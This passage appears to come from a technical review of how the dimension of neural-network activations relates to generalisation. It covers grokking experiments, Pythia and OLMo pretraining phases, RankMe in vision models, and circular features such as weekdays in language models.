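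A good control would penalise the total variance, exempting no directions. If it worked as well, the benefit would come from smaller differences between activations, not from a lower dimension. Another option is a penalty that depends only on each direction's share of the variance. Truong and colleagues report that DeMoss and colleagues induced grokking with a similar penalty on weight matrices. They applied it to the entropy of the normalised singular values, which a network can't reduce just by shrinking its weights.

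The speed-up is also large partly because the baseline is slow. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 removed most of the delay without any penalty on the activations, cutting the average from about 362,000 steps to 27,200.

In transformers, the penalty helped less and sometimes did harm. With 32-dimensional activations and *d*\* = 4, it cut the average from 65,400 steps to 34,100. With 64 dimensions, only two of five networks grokked within 200,000 steps, and with 128 dimensions only one did. All the baseline networks of both sizes grokked, so forcing variance into a few directions can evidently also prevent generalisation. Kazanskii concludes that the target needs retuning for wider transformers.

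### Transferring embeddings from another network

The interventions on entropy and variance change how variance is distributed, regardless of what the directions represent. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) instead transferred learned embeddings from a smaller, weaker network to a larger one, which sped up grokking. This suggests that information in the embeddings can make generalisation happen earlier.

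However, the benefit may not be specific to embeddings. AlquBoj and colleagues mention preliminary trials in which transferring other layers of an MLP seemed to help about as much, so any trained layer could give the second network a head start.

Transfer could also separate the effect of dimension from that of content. Shuffling the rows of a trained embedding matrix destroys the useful order of the numbers without changing the effective dimension. Adding random noise in the unused directions does the reverse, raising the effective dimension while leaving the circles in place. A researcher could start otherwise identical networks from four kinds of embedding:

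| Starting embeddings | Effective dimension | Useful order |
|---|---|---|
| From a trained network | Low | Yes |
| The same, with the rows shuffled | Equally low | No |
| From a trained network, with added noise | High | Yes |
| Random | High | No |

All four sets of initial embeddings should have the same overall size, because size also affects how fast a network learns. If only the order matters, the first and third networks should generalise early, and the second should generalise no earlier than the fourth. If low dimension helps by itself, the network with shuffled embeddings should generalise earlier than the one with random embeddings.

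## Does the pattern hold in image classifiers and language models?

Outside arithmetic, better performance sometimes goes with lower-dimensional activations and sometimes with higher-dimensional ones. The 2022 claim was also about embeddings, which these studies mostly don't measure. An image classifier takes pixels as input and usually has no embedding matrix. A language model has one, but researchers mostly measure its hidden activations, which depend on all the text so far.

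### Delayed generalisation on digits and magnets

Grokking can occur on handwritten digits, but only after some changes to normal training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) cut the MNIST training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplied the usual initial weights of an MLP by a constant (9 in one set of runs). The network quickly fitted the 1,000 images, but its test accuracy improved much later. With the usual initial weights, there was no such delay.

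They attribute the delay to the size of the weights, not to dimension. Large weights can fit the training data in many ways that don't generalise, and weight decay slowly shrinks them to a size where solutions do generalise. The delay should therefore be inversely proportional to the weight decay, which was roughly true on MNIST for weight decays between 0.1 and 1.

*Omnigrok* also tests how much each task depends on a good representation. The inputs for ordinary addition ranged from numbers in order on a line to random vectors, and those for MNIST ranged from images in which every pixel equals the digit's label to the raw images. The choice strongly affected test loss for addition but hardly affected it for MNIST. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark write that a poor representation still gives about 95% accuracy on MNIST, but only random guessing on arithmetic. MNIST is therefore a weak test of the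 2022 claim, because a network can generalise well there without reorganising its representation much.

*Grokking in the Ising Model* (Hutchison and Yevick, 2025) examines the hidden activations directly. The Ising model is a grid of magnets that point up or down, and its energy is lower when more neighbours point the same way. Hutchison and Yevick trained an MLP to sort 4,000 grids of 8 × 8 magnets into four energy bands, with initial weights seven times larger than usual. Test accuracy stayed at about 55% without weight decay, but eventually reached about 83% with weight decay.

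When the network had fitted every training grid and test accuracy was only starting to rise, PCA plots of the activations showed no structure. Just after test accuracy levelled off, the activations for both training and test grids formed clusters, one for each energy band. The network had already classified the training grids perfectly before the clusters appeared, so correct classification alone can't explain them.

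Like the 2022 circle, this evidence is weak because it consists of a few two-component plots judged by eye. Hutchison and Yevick also counted the components needed to explain 90% of the variance, but in the gradients (the changes to the weights that would reduce the loss on each example) rather than the activations. On the training set, that count rose during grokking. Their study shows that the activations became more orderly, but not that their dimension fell.

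### Three phases of language-model pretraining

A language model is usually trained on each text about once, so it can't memorise a small training set first and generalise later. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, still found delays within particular groups of data in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters. The loss on a group of training texts levelled off, and accuracy on related benchmark questions jumped later. The jump is partly a result of the method, because the questions were grouped by the step at which they became reliably correct. The length of the delay is more informative, and the delay was longer for texts that the model learned later.

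The most detailed evidence on dimension comes from Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They analysed saved versions of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. For each version, they took the final-layer activations at the last token (a word or part of one) of 15,000 web texts, and calculated two measures:

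- RankMe is the exponential of the explained-variance entropy, so here it is the same as effective dimension.
- αReQ is the exponent α in the power law λᵢ ∝ *i*^(−α), where λᵢ is the variance along the *i*-th principal component. A larger α means that the variance is more concentrated.

For example, if the variances of 1,000 directions follow the power law exactly, the effective dimension is about 180 for α = 1 and about 5 for α = 2.

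Every model went through the same three phases, although the loss fell almost steadily throughout:

| Phase | Effective dimension | What happened at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Collapses quickly | The learning rate was still rising |
| Expansion | Grows two- to threefold | Memorisation of short word sequences rose to its peak |
| Compression | Falls | Accuracy on factual questions rose sharply |

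Li and colleagues measured memorisation by comparing each Pythia model's predictions with those of an *n*-gram model, which predicts the next token from the longest matching sequence in the training data. About 72% of the matches were at most four tokens long, so the comparison mainly measures knowledge of short phrases. During compression, the similarity between the two models' predictions levelled off or fell slightly, while accuracy on TriviaQA, which contains factual questions, rose sharply. Accuracy on SciQ, which contains multiple-choice science questions, improved during both expansion and compression.

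Over the course of training, SciQ accuracy was higher when the variance was more concentrated:

| Model | Correlation of accuracy with effective dimension | Correlation of accuracy with α |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | −0.76 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1.4B | −0.71 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.64 | 0.69 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.89 | 0.84 |
| Pythia-12B | −0.84 | 0.84 |
| OLMo-2-1B | −0.62 | 0.54 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each compares saved versions of one model from a single training run, so dimension and accuracy could correlate simply because both drift over time. Accuracy also improved during expansion, when the dimension was rising, so the sign of the overall correlation depends partly on how many saved versions come from each phase. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational.

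The rise and fall looks like the entropy curve from 2022, but may have a different cause. Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a toy model with a linear layer and a linear classifier. Compression occurred only if some answers were more common than others and the activations had fewer dimensions than there were possible answers. If either condition was missing, the dimension rose and levelled off. Language models meet both conditions. In modular addition, every remainder is equally common in the full table, and the 2022 transformer had 256-dimensional embeddings for only 53 possible answers, so neither condition is met.

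The leading principal components also play a very different role. In networks that have learned modular addition, a few components can be enough, and removing them destroys the solution. Li and colleagues did the same test on language models:

| Model | SciQ accuracy | Only the top 10 components | Only the top 50 | All but the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 84% | 23% | 32% | 85% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 90% | 20% | 33% | 89% |
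| OLMo-2-7B | 97% | 16% | 31% | 97% |

Guessing at random among the four options would score 25%. The ten strongest components were therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for answering the science questions, and a PCA plot of the first two would show almost nothing about how these models answer them.

Later training can raise or lower the dimension. In a model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning on example answers raised it, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered it. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition maths problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256, so a lower dimension did not always go with better performance. Li and colleagues suggest that the fall in dimension made the model's answers less varied.

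### Better performance with more dimensions

In self-supervised vision models, low-dimensional embeddings are a warning sign. These models are trained without labels, typically to produce similar vectors for two altered copies of the same image. A model can do this too easily by using only a few directions in the embedding space, which leaves little information in the vectors for later tasks.

In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) tested whether dimension predicts how useful such a network will be. They trained 110 networks with five methods and evaluated them on 11 image datasets. Their measure, also called RankMe, is Roy and Vetterli's effective rank. It uses singular values instead of variances, so its values are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues.

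Among networks trained with the same method, those with a higher rank generally allowed more accurate classification. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good performance. On a dataset of car models, for example, the best network trained with one method did not have the highest rank. They also advise against using rank to compare networks trained with different methods.

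They motivate the measure with Cover's theorem, which implies that extra dimensions make it easier for a linear classifier to separate points. For example, if each pair of opposite corners of a square forms a class, no straight line separates the two classes. If the corners are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), adding the product of the coordinates as a third coordinate puts one class at height 1 and the other at height −1, so a plane can separate them.

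Language models also have a stage of high intrinsic dimension in their middle layers. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. They estimated intrinsic dimension with an extension of TwoNN that uses more distant neighbours. The estimates were in the tens, far below the activations' 4,096 dimensions. In four of the models, the estimates peaked roughly between layers 7 and 20 of 32, and in the fifth, OPT, between layers 17 and 23.

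Two controls suggest that the peak comes from processing language. It shrank greatly when the models received the same words in random order, and it was absent in untrained models. The activations also became useful for other tasks, such as classifying film reviews, at roughly the peak. Models in which the peak began earlier tended to predict text better, although only five models were compared. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) reports that layers with a higher intrinsic dimension were better at predicting people's brain responses to language.

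Cheng and colleagues and Li and colleagues both studied Pythia-6.9B, but their findings about training seem to contradict each other. Cheng and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension grew during training in every layer. Li and colleagues found that the effective dimension fell during the later part of training, and that the intermediate layers followed the same pattern.

Both results can be correct, because effective dimension depends on how variance is divided among directions, while intrinsic dimension depends on the distances between close neighbours. Suppose a cloud of points extends widely in two directions and a tenth as far in eight others. Its effective dimension is 2.5, but with enough points, close neighbours differ in all ten directions, and an estimate based on them approaches 10. A model could therefore concentrate more variance in a few directions while developing finer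 distinctions in many others.

### The number of classes can reverse the relation

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared trained models across tasks. The "effective dimension" in this study is the participation ratio of the final activations. Its correlation with accuracy was positive for image classifiers and negative for language models fine-tuned to classify text:

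| Task | Classes | Models | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,000 | 52 | +0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 10 | 11 | +0.98 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 3 | 4 | −0.94 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 2 | 8 | −0.96 |

The value for CIFAR-10 follows from the accuracies and dimensions that Yadav lists for each model. Larger models tend to be more accurate, so Yadav also controlled for the number of parameters. The correlation then rose to 0.67 for ImageNet and remained strong for SST-2, at −0.90.

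The number of classes may explain the change of sign. Complete neural collapse would give *K* classes a participation ratio of *K* − 1, which is 1 for SST-2, 2 for MNLI, 9 for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet with 1,000 classes. The ratio was 1.27 for the best SST-2 model and 4.43 for the worst, and 1.89 for the best MNLI model and 5.21 for the worst. On these two tasks, better models had lower ratios, closer to the value for complete collapse. The 11 CIFAR-10 models had ratios between 1.9 and 4.2, and the better ones were closer to 9 because their ratios were higher.

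Yadav's PCA experiment fits this explanation. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so *K* − 1 is nine. Reducing a ResNet18 classifier's 512-dimensional activations to their top nine components lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.05 percentage points, but reducing them to eight lowered it by 3 points.

Yadav interprets this experiment, together with one that added noise, as evidence that dimension affects accuracy. The PCA result shows that the classifier can do without most directions, but accuracy didn't improve when they were gone. The noise experiment is harder to interpret. Random noise spreads the activations over more directions and also destroys information, so it would lower accuracy even if dimension had no effect. Across three classifiers, the rise in dimension and the fall in accuracy correlated strongly (−0.94), but the individual results differed greatly:

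| Classifier | Increase in participation ratio | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 219 | −1.5 points |
| ResNet34 | 217 | −1.7 points |
| DenseNet121 | 666 | −75.7 points |

Two of the classifiers lost almost no accuracy when their participation ratio rose from about 10 to well over 200. High dimensionality therefore does not in itself reduce accuracy, as long as the useful directions remain.

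Yadav also reports a correlation of 0.69 across 15 models that generate text, but it is between two measures of dimension, not between dimension and accuracy. One measure is the final dimension and the other is the logarithm of the final dimension divided by the first layer's dimension, so some correlation is automatic.

### What compression gains and loses

A theoretical result helps explain why the relation can go either way. Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, prove an upper limit on a trained network's average loss on new data. Leaving out smaller terms and constants, it has the form

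loss on new data ≤ training loss + sensitivity × *n*^(−1/*d*) + cost of lost information

Here *n* is the number of examples and *d* is the intrinsic dimension of a layer's activations. "Sensitivity" is how strongly the output and the loss respond to small changes in those activations.

The middle term is smaller when the dimension *d* is low, because a sample covers a low-dimensional shape more densely. With 10,000 examples, *n*^(−1/*d*) is 0.10 for *d* = 4 and 0.63 for *d* = 20. The last term is the error of the best possible prediction from that layer. It grows if the layer discards information that the answer depends on, which limits how far compression can help. For example, a layer that gives every input the same vector has dimension zero, but is useless for prediction because it can't distinguish one input from another.

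This trade-off may explain why the task and the layer matter. A network trained for a single task can discard whatever that task doesn't need, but a self-supervised network must keep information for tasks its designers haven't chosen yet. Similarly, the middle layers of a language model combine information from the text, while the layers near the output must produce one prediction. However, the theorem gives only an upper limit, so it can't predict which of two networks will be more accurate.

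Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, studied TabPFN-3, a 24-layer transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. On 272 classification datasets, the number of components needed for 90% of the variance rose in the early layers, stayed high in the middle and fell near the output. Datasets with a larger late fall also showed a larger increase in class separation.

But the late compression was often unnecessary for choosing the answer. For 72% of examples, the predicted class had settled by layer 9, yet their activations still compressed afterwards. Similarly, the embeddings of some grokking networks keep compressing long after the networks generalise.

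### Circles in language models

Some language models contain circles like those in modular addition, but in specific subspaces of their activations. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into many simpler features, grouped related features, and applied PCA to each group separately. PCA of all the activations would mix the weekdays with everything else the model represents.

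Symmetry in word statistics alone could produce a circle of weekdays, without any arithmetic. Suppose that the similarity of two weekdays depends only on how many days apart they are, because neighbouring days appear in more similar contexts. With the similarities from the earlier example of 53 numbers, PCA gives a perfect circle in calendar order that accounts for 65% of the variance.

The calendar order is still unlikely to be accidental, since only one in 360 random arrangements of seven points on a ring has it. To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When they moved the activations to a different day's position on the circle, the answers shifted accordingly.

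A curve in a language model's activations can also span more than two linear dimensions. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. They averaged the activations for each number of characters since the last line break and applied PCA to the averages. The averages lay along a twisting one-dimensional curve, and six components captured about 95% of the variance. Changing the activations in the subspace spanned by these components also changed the model's line-break predictions, which is evidence that the model uses the curve.
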